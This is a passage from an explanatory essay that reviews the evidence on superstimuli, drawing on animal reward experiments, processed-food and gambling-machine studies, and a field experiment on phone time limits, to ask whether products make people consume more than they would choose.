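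The case of beetles trying to mate with beer bottles is better known but is weaker evidence. In September 1981 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz noticed male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded brown bottles in Western Australia. They put four bottles on open ground, and within half an hour two had attracted beetles. Six males mounted the bottles. One male stayed while ants bit his genitals. None left until the entomologists removed it, according to their paper, as quoted in KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013).

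The beer bottles had the golden-brown colour of a female jewel beetle and small bumps like those on her wing cases. Crew reports in *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* that males ignored bottles of other shades. Gwynne and Rentz's observations, published in 1983, showed that males mistake bottles for mates and persist despite serious harm to themselves. They did not show that males prefer bottles to females, because no test let a male choose between the two. KUNC's story that brewers removed the bumps to save the beetles seems to be a rumour.

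### Peak shift

Animals can also learn to prefer an exaggeration. In an example from Scientific American's *Extreme Function*, a rat that gets cheese for choosing a rectangle over a square then prefers a longer, thinner rectangle to the original. Psychologists call this peak shift, because the strongest response moves beyond the rewarded stimulus, away from the unrewarded one.

The classic explanation is that reward and non-reward each spread to similar stimuli, and the animal responds to the difference. Suppose that all the shapes are 4 cm high, and that the rat gets cheese for a length of 5 cm and nothing for 4 cm. With invented numbers:

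| Length | Attraction learnt from the 5 cm shape | Avoidance learnt from the 4 cm shape | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 cm | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 cm | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 7 cm | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The rat prefers a length of 6 cm, although nobody has ever rewarded it for choosing that length. H. M. Hanson (1959) found a similar pattern in pigeons that he had trained to peck at one colour of light and not at another. They pecked most at a colour slightly different from the one they had been trained to peck, and this difference was larger when the two training colours were more alike.

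Peak shift alone cannot explain Ross-Smith's result, because many of her chicks hatched in an incubator and had never seen an adult's bill. But *A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviewed studies of animals from insects to humans and found no difference in principle between learnt peak shift and inborn supernormal responses. This makes it easier to apply the idea of superstimuli to new products. Someone who has learnt to enjoy funny videos might respond more strongly to an exaggerated version, whether or not their ancestors had anything similar.

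How much exaggerating a stimulus strengthens the response depends on which property changes. Ghirlanda and Enquist found that when a change only rearranges stimulation, as a change of colour does, the response peaks close to the familiar stimulus and is not much stronger there. When the change increases intensity, as with a louder sound, the response often keeps rising. Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj (2005), in *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution*, describe the learnt preference as directional but limited. People can also avoid peak shift by using a rule, and *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* reports that the shift emerges when something hinders them from doing so.

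### Wanting without liking

Pecks and retrievals measure how strongly something attracts an animal, but not whether the animal enjoys it. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson found ways to measure the two separately. To measure liking, they used the faces rats make. A rat licks its lips when it tastes sugar and gapes when it tastes something bitter, much as a human baby does. The experimenter puts the taste into the rat's mouth through a tube, so the rat does not have to seek it. To measure wanting, researchers record how fast an animal runs to a reward, how hard it works for it, or whether it eats at all.

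Many scientists had thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. Berridge and Robinson used a toxin to destroy almost all the dopamine in the reward areas of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they licked their lips at sugar as usual. Peciña and colleagues (2003) tried the reverse with mutant mice that had about 70% more dopamine than normal between their brain cells. These mice ran to a sweet reward more eagerly than ordinary mice but showed no more pleasure when they tasted it.

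Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013) even made rats want something they had only ever disliked. They taught rats that when a metal lever appeared, they would get a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and the rats learnt to shrink from the lever. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made them crave salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed up and nibbled it, before they could discover that salt now tasted good.

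Similar evidence comes from people who take drugs that imitate dopamine. Weintraub and colleagues (2010) studied 3,090 patients with Parkinson's disease. Among those on such drugs, 17.1% had a problem with compulsive gambling, buying, sex or eating, compared with 6.9% of the others. Doctors had not assigned the drugs at random, and nobody measured how much the patients enjoyed these activities. Still, some patients develop the problem soon after starting the drug and lose it after stopping, which is difficult to attribute to character.

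Berridge and Robinson's theory of addiction is that repeated drug use makes the wanting system more sensitive, while pleasure stays the same or fades. It is less clear how far this applies to feeds and games, which reach the brain through the eyes and ears and affect dopamine much less than cocaine does. But if wanting can grow without any increase in pleasure, a product might keep people using it while giving them little pleasure, and the surveys about Nozick's experience machine would be about the wrong danger.

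### Drugs against something better

In some of the most alarming animal experiments, the animals had almost nothing to do except take a drug. Bozarth and Wise (1985) let rats press a lever for as much intravenous cocaine as they wanted. Within 30 days, 90% of them had died, compared with 36% of rats with the same access to heroin.

The psychologist Bruce Alexander suspected that laboratory rats took drugs partly because they were caged. In the late 1970s he and his colleagues built Rat Park, an enclosure with about 200 times the floor area of a laboratory cage, where rats of both sexes lived together. Rats there and in ordinary cages could drink either water or a morphine solution, sweetened to hide its bitterness. The caged rats drank much more morphine, and in one condition the caged males drank 19 times as much as the males in the park.

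The Rat Park experiments are weak evidence that surroundings affect addiction, though popular accounts often leave this out. The experiments used few animals, and rats that refuse a bitter drink may dislike the taste rather than the drug. When Bruce Petrie (1996) repeated the work, housing had no reliable effect. His rats showed less interest in morphine in both settings, perhaps because the strain had changed. Stronger evidence comes from Solinas and colleagues (2008), who gave mice cocaine and then moved some of them to large cages with toys and running wheels. After 30 days, those mice showed much weaker signs of addiction than mice in plain cages, so surroundings can matter a good deal.

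In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007), Lenoir and colleagues let rats choose between two levers, one for a dose of intravenous cocaine and the other for a brief drink of water sweetened with saccharin. Ninety-four percent of the rats preferred the saccharin. Neither larger doses of cocaine nor a history of escalating cocaine use changed this preference. Cantin and colleagues (2010) found in a follow-up that even among the heaviest users, fewer than 15% kept choosing cocaine.

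This result could mean that cocaine is less compelling than it seemed from the experiments on rats in bare cages, or that sweetness is more compelling than previously thought. Lenoir and colleagues leaned towards the second explanation and warned that very sweet diets might override self-control. Saccharin is sweeter than almost anything in nature and contains no calories, which makes it a superstimulus by Tinbergen's definition. Timing also favoured saccharin, because a rat tastes it immediately, while cocaine takes several seconds to act.

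*Volitional Social Interaction Prevents Drug Addiction in Rat Models* (Venniro et al., 2018) studied rats that had learnt to press a lever for methamphetamine or heroin. The rats could instead press another lever that opened a door to a companion. They overwhelmingly chose the companion, including rats that scored high on a test of addiction-like behaviour. But more of them went back to the drug when the researchers delayed the door's opening or gave them an electric shock for choosing the companion.

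Animals do not always choose an alternative reward over a drug. Aigner and Balster (1978) let rhesus monkeys choose between cocaine and food every 15 minutes for eight days. The monkeys chose cocaine almost every time and lost weight. Lenoir's group later found that long daily access to heroin made rats more likely to choose the drug over a sweet drink.

Together, these experiments suggest that how much of a drug an animal takes is a poor guide to the drug's power unless we know what else was available. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a feed has a similar implication, since people in the model leave sooner when they have something better to do. Venniro's delays suggest that the alternative also has to be easy to reach. Someone who much prefers a friend's company to a phone may still choose the phone at eleven at night if the friend lives across town.

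### Buying reward directly

Electrical stimulation of the brain can reward an animal without food, a drug or a companion. James Olds and Peter Milner (1954) implanted electrodes in rats' brains and connected them to a lever, so that each press delivered a brief current. When the electrode was in certain places, the rats pressed the lever repeatedly, one of them more than 7,500 times in 12 hours.

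Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) found that some rats would even starve for brain stimulation. The rats could eat during only one hour a day, when they could press one lever for food and another for stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region that helps control hunger, spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they wasted away. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, one of the places Olds and Milner had stimulated, ate enough. This is the closest animal parallel to the gamers who played until they died.

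That result depended on the short session, though. Valenstein and Beer (1964) let rats stimulate themselves at any hour for weeks, with food and water always available. The rats pressed often but settled into a routine that left time to eat and sleep, and they kept their weight. Hursh and Natelson (1981) found that effort mattered too. Rats preferred stimulation to food when both took few presses, but as each reward required more presses, they cut back sharply on stimulation and kept working for food.

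Few people have been able to stimulate their own brains in this way. In the early 1970s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in a young man's brain as part of an indefensible attempt to change his homosexuality. In three-hour sessions, the patient pressed the stimulation button up to 1,500 times, and he protested when Heath's team disconnected him. Berridge later noted that the man had reported arousal and an urge to press again, but gave little sign of the intense pleasure that people usually assume he felt. He too may have wanted the stimulation without liking it much.

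*Compulsive Thalamic Self-Stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a case that lasted much longer. Surgeons had implanted an electrode in a 48-year-old woman's thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. She discovered that it could also produce erotic sensations. At the worst point she used it all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. She tampered with the device to make it stronger. At times she begged her family to limit her access to it, then soon demanded it back.

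She handed over the stimulator as an improvised commitment device, but this failed because she could reverse it. Unlike the rats, she could say that she wanted to stop, so she was overconsuming by her own standard. However, this is a single case of someone in chronic pain with a wire in her brain, and no product on sale today works that way.

### From rats to products

The egg and electrode experiments establish claim 1 for some animals and some responses. They also suggest how an unintended superstimulus might arise. Tinbergen found the striped rod by varying the models and counting pecks, without needing to understand a chick's brain. A company running A/B tests does much the same, though it can try far more versions on far more subjects. But Ross-Smith's thickest rods and the chicks' boredom with the overused red-patched model suggest that this kind of search can run into limits.

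Animal experiments cannot test claim 2, because a rat that chooses saccharin over food may be making a nutritional mistake without feeling any conflict. Experimenters can change one feature of an apparatus, as a test of claim 3 requires, and Venniro's delayed door shows that a small change can matter a lot. But they can't ask the rat which version it would have chosen in advance, so they can't separate an addictive feature from a merely engaging one.

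The animal evidence on claim 4 supports opposite forecasts. Bozarth and Wise's rats gave up everything else for a drug, while most of Venniro's rats chose company over a drug. Which group people will resemble depends on what they have besides the product and on whether they can change their surroundings, as the caged rats could not.

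## Laboratory studies of people: processed food, gambling machines and personalised video

People, unlike rats, can report whether they enjoyed something and whether they wanted more of it. In a laboratory, researchers can also control what people receive and weigh what they leave. The strongest laboratory experiments are about food. Gambling experiments mostly measure reactions to single spins, and much of the laboratory work on personalised video measures brain activity.

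### Processed food

Until 2019 no randomised trial had shown that ultra-processed food makes people eat more. The term covers industrial products made mostly from cheap ingredients and additives, with little whole food. In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) kept 20 adults on a hospital ward for four weeks. The participants ate an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed one for the other two, in random order. The meals offered on both diets had about the same calories, sugar, fat, salt and fibre. The researchers provided about twice as much food as the participants needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked.

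Participants ate 508 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kg on it and lost 0.9 kg on the other, but rated the two diets about equally pleasant and reported similar hunger and fullness. Some writers have suggested that manufacturers engineer such food to have supernormal appeal. The amounts people ate fit that idea better than their ratings do, because they ate more of the ultra-processed food without liking it more. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the food was more moreish without being more valuable to the person eating it.

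A Japanese trial found an even larger gap of 814 kilocalories a day. But it had only nine participants, all men, and the two diets differed a good deal in fibre, according to *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*.

*Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025), the longest of these trials, had a more mixed result. It recruited 55 overweight staff from a London hospital, nearly all of them women, who ate each diet at home for eight weeks. Both diets followed official British advice on healthy eating. People lost about 2% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1% on the ultra-processed diet, which the researchers had expected to cause weight gain. Ultra-processed food had supplied two-thirds of their calories before the trial, so the trial's version was probably healthier than what they usually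 ate. Their weight loss on it counts against treating all ultra-processed food as a superstimulus.

The London trial, known as UPDATE, also came closest to testing claim 2, that people consume more than they themselves think best. On the minimally processed diet, participants reported more control over their cravings and less difficulty resisting a food they craved. But they seemed less willing to stay on that diet. Ten of the 12 people who dropped out did so during it, and none during the ultra-processed one. Participants also rated the minimally processed diet lower for taste and for delivery and preparation.

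### Why people ate more

One explanation is energy density, the number of calories in a gram of food. Hall and colleagues' two diets matched in energy density only when the drinks, which had extra fibre dissolved in them, were counted. Without the drinks, the ultra-processed food had about 85% more calories per gram. Another explanation is speed. Soft food needs little chewing, so people can eat a lot before they feel full, and the participants did eat faster on the ultra-processed diet. A third is that many of these foods are "hyperpalatable", which means they combine fat with sugar, fat with salt, or carbohydrate with salt.

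Hall (2024), in *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods*, presented interim results from a trial designed to separate the effects of energy density from those of hyperpalatability. Each participant ate four diets, one week per diet. The table covers the first 18 people.

| Diet | Kilocalories per gram, without drinks | Share of calories from hyperpalatable foods | Extra kilocalories eaten per day |
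|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 0.99 | 53% | – |
| Ultra-processed, low in both | 1.01 | 55% | about 170 |
| Ultra-processed, dense | 1.90 | 56% | about 800 |
| Ultra-processed, dense and hyperpalatable | 1.95 | 74% | about 1,000 |

Density made by far the largest difference. The extra 170 kilocalories on the ultra-processed diet low in both density and hyperpalatable food were not statistically significant, and neither were the 200 that came with more hyperpalatable food. Hall told Liebman in an interview for the magazine Nutrition Action that additives do not seem very important for overeating. But the trial was a somewhat weaker test of hyperpalatability, because the researchers nearly doubled the density while raising the hyperpalatable share only from 56% to 74%. Even the minimally processed diet was more than half hyperpalatable. The final figures may also differ, since the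 trial ended in August 2025 with 66 people enrolled, according to BiotechHunter's *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism*.

Eating speed did not differ significantly between Hall's four diets, so it cannot explain those results, but it can by itself affect how much people eat. In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) gave 41 adults two diets for two weeks each. Both diets were almost entirely ultra-processed, equally energy-dense and equally liked, but one consisted of foods whose texture makes people eat slowly. On that diet, people ate 369 fewer kilocalories a day. They were no hungrier and no less satisfied, and only four of them guessed the experiment's purpose. The slow diet also contained less fat, but adjusting for this left a difference of about 310 kilocalories a day.

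This is close to the experiment needed to test claim 3, except that nobody asked the participants which diet they would have chosen in advance. But if people are just as satisfied without the extra 369 kilocalories, they probably didn't value the extra food much. It is less clear that manufacturers choose soft textures to make people eat more, since food can be soft for many reasons, and some foods, such as mashed potato, are soft without industrial processing.

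The mixture of fat and carbohydrate may matter as well. Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025), in *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, reanalysed the meals from the 2019 trial using a "blend index":

blend = 1 − |2x − 1|

Here x is carbohydrate's share of the combined calories from carbohydrate and fat. A food with an even split scores 1, and a food that gets 90% of those calories from carbohydrate scores 0.2. People ate more calories in meals with a more even blend, and the ultra-processed lunches averaged 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the unprocessed ones. The reanalysis also found that all 20 participants ate a greater weight of food on the unprocessed diet, 57% more on average, mainly because they chose so much fruit and vegetables. So people do not just eat until they reach a fixed weight of food. Brunstrom and colleagues suggest that the participants were seeking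 vitamins and minerals, an interesting guess that is hard to establish after the fact.

Protein is another possible explanation. Participants in the 2019 trial ate almost the same amount of protein on both diets, and Hall and colleagues calculated that eating more to get enough protein could explain at most half of the extra calories. In *Short-term effects of high-protein, lower-carbohydrate ultra-processed foods on human energy balance*, 21 people ate about 200 fewer kilocalories a day when their ultra-processed food contained more protein, but they still ate more than they burned.

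Critics say these findings undermine the case against processing. Ball (2026), in *What if we've got ultra-processed foods wrong?*, describes a reanalysis of the trials which concluded that the evidence for an effect of processing itself was weak at best, because the ultra-processed diets also tended to be softer and denser. *Exposure to processing from ultraprocessed diets and in feeding studies* makes a similar argument about density. This is a serious objection to putting "ultra-processed" on a warning label, but it matters less for the question of superstimuli, because a manufacturer who makes food soft and dense has still made people eat more of it. The trials don't establish that industry has a special power to do this, because none of them compared a factory product with an equally soft and dense home-cooked meal.

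### Milkshakes and dopamine

A stronger claim is that ultra-processed food acts on the brain like an addictive drug, by triggering a large release of dopamine. In *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable* (2024), Darcey, Guo and colleagues tested this with the same scanning method researchers use for drugs. They injected a radioactive tracer that attaches to dopamine receptors. Dopamine released by the brain displaces some of the tracer, so the signal falls. Stimulant drugs typically reduce the signal by 10–20%.

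Darcey and colleagues scanned fifty adults after an overnight fast and again starting half an hour after they began drinking a milkshake high in fat and sugar. On average, the dopamine signal did not change. Individual responses varied widely and had no reliable relationship to body fat. Earlier studies had found a response, including the pilot *Milkshake Acutely Stimulates Dopamine Release in Ventral and Dorsal Striatum* (Carnell, Steele and colleagues, 2023). Darcey and colleagues suspect that some of these earlier results, which came from much smaller groups, were false positives.

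The milkshake result is good evidence against comparing milkshakes to cocaine, but not against milkshakes being addictive. Nicotine reduces the signal by only about 5%, and some studies have detected no effect, yet few people doubt that cigarettes are addictive. The researchers also excluded people with a history of eating disorders or addiction, who might respond differently. In exploratory analyses, people whose dopamine rose enjoyed the milkshake more and wanted more of it, and those with larger responses tended to eat more chocolate chip cookies at a later buffet. These correlations were weak and need repeating.

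### Gambling machines

A slot machine pays out on a variable-ratio schedule, which means that a reward comes after an unpredictable number of tries. If a machine pays on one spin in ten on average, the chance of winning on the next spin is still one in ten after nine losses, so the player never reaches a point at which the next reward is clearly far away. If the machine paid on exactly every tenth spin, the moment after a payout would be an obvious time to stop. Pigeons that get grain on a variable-ratio schedule peck fast, rarely pause, and keep pecking long after the grain runs out.

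Unpredictability alone does not explain why people find slot machines so absorbing. A weekly lottery is just as unpredictable, but a slot machine can give several hundred results an hour.

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years interviewing machine gamblers and designers in Las Vegas. In *Addiction by Design* (2012), she described an industry that adjusted everything from seating to sound to increase "time on device". Many of the heavy gamblers she met no longer played mainly to win, but to stay in a trance-like "zone" in which their worries disappeared. Her fieldwork is good evidence of what designers were trying to do and of what heavy play feels like. However, it cannot measure how much each feature adds to play, and many of the people she interviewed already had gambling problems.

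One technique Schüll described produces near misses, losing spins that look almost like a jackpot. In many machines a computer chip chooses the result from a long list of possible stops, then moves the visible reels to match. Designers can assign many of those stops to the blank spaces beside the jackpot symbol. The symbol then lands just above or below the winning line far more often than a player would expect from looking at the reels.

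In *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* (2009), Clark, Lawrence and colleagues studied near misses using a simplified slot machine. People found near misses less pleasant than complete misses, but near misses made them want to play more, though only when they had arranged the gamble themselves. This makes sense if people treat the machine as a game of skill. Just missing the bullseye in darts tells a player that they are getting close, whereas a near miss on a slot machine gives no information about the next spin. The result also resembles the wanting without liking that Berridge and Robinson found in rats.

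Whether near misses make people gamble for longer is less certain. *Autonomic responses during Gambling* cites several experiments in which people played longer when about 30% of spins were near misses. But in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2020) tested pigeons and then people, and near misses did not make either group persist for longer. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, a systematic review, reports that ten of 11 studies linked near misses to large increases in skin conductance, a measure of sweating that indicates arousal. Results differ on whether these increases are larger than those after wins or complete misses. Overall, there is reasonable evidence that near misses excite and frustrate people, but weaker evidence that they make people play for longer.

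Modern machines also let people bet on many lines at once. This can produce what researchers call a loss disguised as a win. Suppose a player bets 100 credits, five on each of 20 lines, and two lines pay a total of 30. The machine flashes, plays a cheerful tune and announces a win of 30 credits, although the player has lost 70.

Such spins can make a machine seem much more generous than it is. If a player bets 100 credits on each of ten spins, and one pays 800, three pay 30 and six pay nothing, she gets back 890 of the 1,000 credits she bet. She hears winning sounds on four spins, although only one paid more than she bet on it.

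The psychologist Mike Dixon and his colleagues measured slot machine players' physical arousal. *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* reports that wins raised skin conductance more than losses did, and that larger wins raised it more than smaller ones. In a 2010 experiment with novice players, Dixon's group found that losses disguised as wins produced about as much arousal as real wins.

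Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour*, then varied the sound that followed these spins. Their simulated machine played the usual celebratory sounds in one condition and the negative sound of an ordinary loss in another. Players tend to wait longer before the next spin when they think they have won. With the negative sound, their pauses became more like those after a loss, and they gave lower estimates of how often they had won.

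The odds and payouts had not changed, so the sound must have caused part of the error. The experiment isolates a design feature, as claim 3 requires, but it measures what players believed they had won rather than how much they gambled. A player who knows she has just lost 70 credits may still press the button again. But losses disguised as wins are easier to condemn than most engaging features, because they work partly by misleading people, and few players would choose in advance to be misled about their money.

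### Personalised video

There is much less laboratory research on personalised video. According to *A Systematic Review of Structural and Functional MRI Studies*, Su and colleagues (2021) scanned the brains of 30 TikTok users while they watched clips from their own recommendations and clips that TikTok offers new users. The participants had not seen any of the clips before. The personalised clips produced more activity in parts of the default mode network, a set of regions that is active when people daydream or think about themselves.

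*Medial prefrontal cortex and anteromedial thalamus interaction regulates goal-directed behavior* compared recommended video clips with randomly assembled ones. The researchers had studied a circuit between the front of the brain and the thalamus in animals that worked to stimulate their own brains, and wanted to know whether video would activate the same areas in people. Recommended clips activated these areas more than rest did, but random clips also activated similar areas.

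Some writers go well beyond these findings. *Research Insights on ‘Problematic Use of Short Video’* reports that problematic users show high activity in a part of the brain's reward system when they watch personalised clips, and suggests that activating this area over a long period can create a desire for short videos and lead to problematic use. But the same area responds to food, music and good news, so its activity may be weak evidence that someone is hooked. As an invented example, suppose that 10 of 100 viewers are hooked, and that the area is active in 9 of them and in 72 of the 90 who are simply enjoying themselves. Then only 9 of the 81 people with an active reward area, or 11%, are hooked, barely more than the 10% among all viewers. The same problem arises whenever a brain area responds to many different things.

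Comparisons of heavy and light users are also hard to interpret, because a difference between their brains could have caused the heavy use, resulted from it, or come from something else, such as poor sleep.

We would also expect stronger brain activity during recommended clips if the recommendations were good, because people tend to find videos about their own interests more rewarding and more relevant to themselves. A scan therefore cannot show whether a feed is more interesting or only harder to stop watching, which is the distinction in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. In a better experiment, researchers would ask people how long they meant to watch, give them either a personalised or a generic feed, let them leave whenever they liked, and later ask whether they were glad they had stayed.

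### From the laboratory to ordinary life

Most of these effects were measured in a few dozen people over days or weeks, and some may fade. In the 2019 food trial, the gap in intake between the diets averaged 508 kilocalories a day over both weeks but 459 in the second week. If it had kept shrinking at that rate, it would have vanished within about seven weeks. *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* (Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes, 2026) concludes that the extra eating in the ward trials was probably temporary. It also cites a 2025 trial in 43 men, by Preston and colleagues, that found no difference in calorie intake between the two kinds of diet.

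A straight-line projection from two weeks is not very reliable, though. Forde and colleagues saw no sign that the effect of texture faded over 14 days, and in UPDATE, people had still lost more weight on the minimally processed diet after eight weeks. Some lasting effect therefore seems more likely than none, but the first trial's figure of 500 kilocalories a day probably overestimates the effect over years.

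Laboratory settings could bias the results in either direction. People in the ward trial had free food in very large portions and could not leave, which probably encouraged them to eat. They also saw no advertising or prices. In ordinary life, price would be another reason to choose the ultra-processed meals, since Hall and colleagues calculated that their ingredients were about 30% cheaper for the same calories. In gambling experiments, people usually play for small stakes, often with the researchers' money, so they have little reason either to stop early or to chase their losses. People watching videos in a brain scanner can't stop and do something else as they could at home.

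## Field experiments that pay or help people to use their phones less

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott and colleagues tested claim 2, that many people consume more than they themselves think best, by tracking how people used their own phones for about three months in 2020. They recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads that did not mention phones or social media, and 1,933 people finished the study. Each participant installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that checked every five seconds which app was on the screen.

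The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these six combined. The researchers call this social media use, although people also use browsers for other things. In the first survey, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount, and almost nobody said too little. The rest wanted to use their phones less, by 34% on average.

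To measure habit formation, the researchers offered a random quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the six apps over three weeks. These people used the apps 56 minutes a day less than people without the offer, a reduction of 39%. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less therefore made it easier to use them less later. The size of the response to $2.50 an hour, about a third of the federal minimum wage, also suggests that people did not value much of this use highly.

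To measure self-control problems, the researchers let a random 60% of participants set a daily time limit on any app. Changes took effect only the next day, and nobody earned anything by setting a limit. Even so, 89% set a limit low enough to restrict them at some point, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks of the study. Access to limits reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. But about half of that time went to other apps on the same phone, so total phone use fell by only about ten minutes a day. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks.

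### How 22 minutes becomes 48

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total, which is more than twice the reduction that the limits produced. The difference comes from their model, in which temptation raises use today and habit carries some of the increase into the future. Past use builds up a habit stock, s. If x is average daily use during a three-week period, the stock in the next period is

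s(next) = ρ × (s + x)

where ρ is the share that survives from one period to the next. In the simpler of the paper's two versions, use in any period is

x = λs + (ξ + γ − P)/k

The other letters mean the following:

- λ is how much each unit of the habit stock adds to use.
- ξ is the appeal the apps would have without habit or temptation.
- γ is temptation, the extra value that an hour of use seems to have in the moment but did not have when the person planned the day.
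- P is what an hour of use costs, which is normally nothing but was $2.50 for people who lost that much of their bonus.
- k is how quickly the value of another hour falls as use rises.

Becker and Murphy's model of rational addiction has a habit stock but no γ, so its addict never wants a limit.

In the payment treatment, a cost of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes (0.93 hours), so k is 2.50/0.93, or about 2.68. After the payments ended, about a third of the reduction remained over the next three weeks (19 of 56 minutes), and about two-thirds of that remained over the following three (12 of 19 minutes). This implies that ρ is about 0.30 and λ about 1.15. The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes (0.405 hours) in the first three weeks. If they removed all temptation, γ is 2.68 × 0.405, or $1.09 an hour, and a charge of that amount would reduce use to what people would have chosen in advance.

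Without temptation, use falls by 24.3 minutes at first. The habit stock then shrinks, which reduces use further. In the long run, each minute of reduction leads to another λρ/(1 − ρ) = 0.49 minutes through habit, and that reduction leads to a further one. The total is

24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

which is 31% of 153.

The model also allows people to be only partly aware of what drives their phone use. Participants who had no limits and were not paid to cut their use predicted how much they would use their phones over the next three weeks. They had just seen their recent figures and could earn money for accuracy, but they underestimated their use by about 6 minutes a day. According to the model, they foresaw about three-quarters of their temptation.

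People understood habit better, but did not act on it. They correctly predicted that the bonus would keep reducing their use after it ended. They also knew about the bonus three weeks before it began, so someone who planned ahead would have cut back early to make the paid weeks easier. The model predicts an early reduction of 16 minutes a day for such a person, but the actual reduction was about 2 minutes. This is hard to reconcile with rational addiction. It also suggests that telling people that apps are habit-forming may not change their use much, because these people already knew.

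About half of the 48 minutes comes from the habit part of the model, which the experiment did not confirm. The model predicted that the reduction from limits would grow from 24 minutes to about 41 by the fourth three-week period, but it shrank to 19 minutes in the final week. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. The estimate could also be too low, because they assumed that the limits removed all temptation, although people often overrode them, and most of their alternative assumptions give larger estimates. The 22 minutes is a solid measurement, but the 48 minutes is a reasonable extrapolation that could be much too high or much too low.

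### What the overuse costs

Temptation of $1.09 an hour does not mean that each excess hour costs a person $1.09. The first minute beyond the planned amount is almost worth having, and only the last is worth $1.09 an hour less than it costs in time. The average loss is half of that, so the loss per day is

½ × 0.405 hours × $1.09 ≈ $0.22

or $4.62 over three weeks, close to the $4.20 that people would give up to keep their limits. In their 2026 policy brief, Allcott and colleagues extend this to the 254 million social media users in the United States:

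$4.62 × 52/3 × 254 million ≈ $20.3 billion a year

That is about $80 per user. The brief compares this loss with estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. By these figures, people lose much less from overuse than they gain from the product.

Both figures are rough. The loss is based on the initial 24 minutes and leaves out what habit adds, as well as any slow effects on sleep or friendships. The surplus depends on how much money people want for giving up a platform, and they may want more because of temptation or because all their friends are still on it.

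Participants also differ widely from the average. In the model, self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22% of participants, more than 60 minutes for 32%, and more than 100 minutes for 13%. These estimates support claim 2 for "many people" in this sample, but not for everyone.

Using the apps less slightly improved subjective well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations in the group that earned the bonus and by a statistically insignificant 0.04 in the group with limits. People mainly reported better concentration and less distraction, with no significant changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. Both groups were less likely to say that they used their phones for longer than they intended or lost sleep because of them. On a combined survey measure, the benefits were two to three times as large for people who, at the start, had wanted to cut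 down or had scored high on an addiction scale.

Allcott and colleagues list several reasons for caution about their results. The experiment began in the first months of the pandemic, when people had more free time, though participants' answers about 2019 suggest they had similar self-control problems then. Short-form video has grown enormously since. The participants were adults with an average age of 34 and were not representative of the country, but weighting the sample to match it raises the estimate of overuse. The surveys also guided people step by step through setting limits that matched their own ideal, and Allcott and colleagues expect that a limit people had to find in a settings menu would have less effect.

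### Limits that people can override

A commitment device has to be strict enough to matter but not so strict that people abandon it. Someone whose messaging app locks at ten may regret it if a friend needs a lift home later that night. To study this trade-off, the researchers randomly assigned each person with limits to one of five versions. One let them extend a limit immediately, three made them wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and one allowed no extension that day. For example, someone with a 30-minute limit on Instagram and the two-minute version would see a reminder after half an hour, ask for more time, and then wait two minutes.

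The delay is meant to help because temptation may fade quickly. A person deciding whether to use Instagram two minutes from now is less tempted than one deciding whether to use it now, so the decision should be closer to what they would have planned. The time limits built into Apple and Google phones mostly allow an immediate override. As of June 2026, Allcott and colleagues had not published a comparison of the five versions, so it is unclear how long the delay needs to be. But overrides clearly weakened the limits people set, which would have cut their use of all apps by 53 minutes a day from its earlier level if they had kept to them.

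Choosing a commitment device is also imperfect evidence of a self-control problem. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered 1,248 people contracts committing them to go to the gym. Many accepted and exercised more, but their choices partly reflected mistaken beliefs and noise. Some people may say yes to any offer that sounds sensible. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept and adjusted limits for 12 weeks, whereas a gym contract is a single unfamiliar decision. The people who used limits most also tended to report more addiction and a stronger wish to cut down. This is a good reply, but the $4.20 may still reflect some noise.

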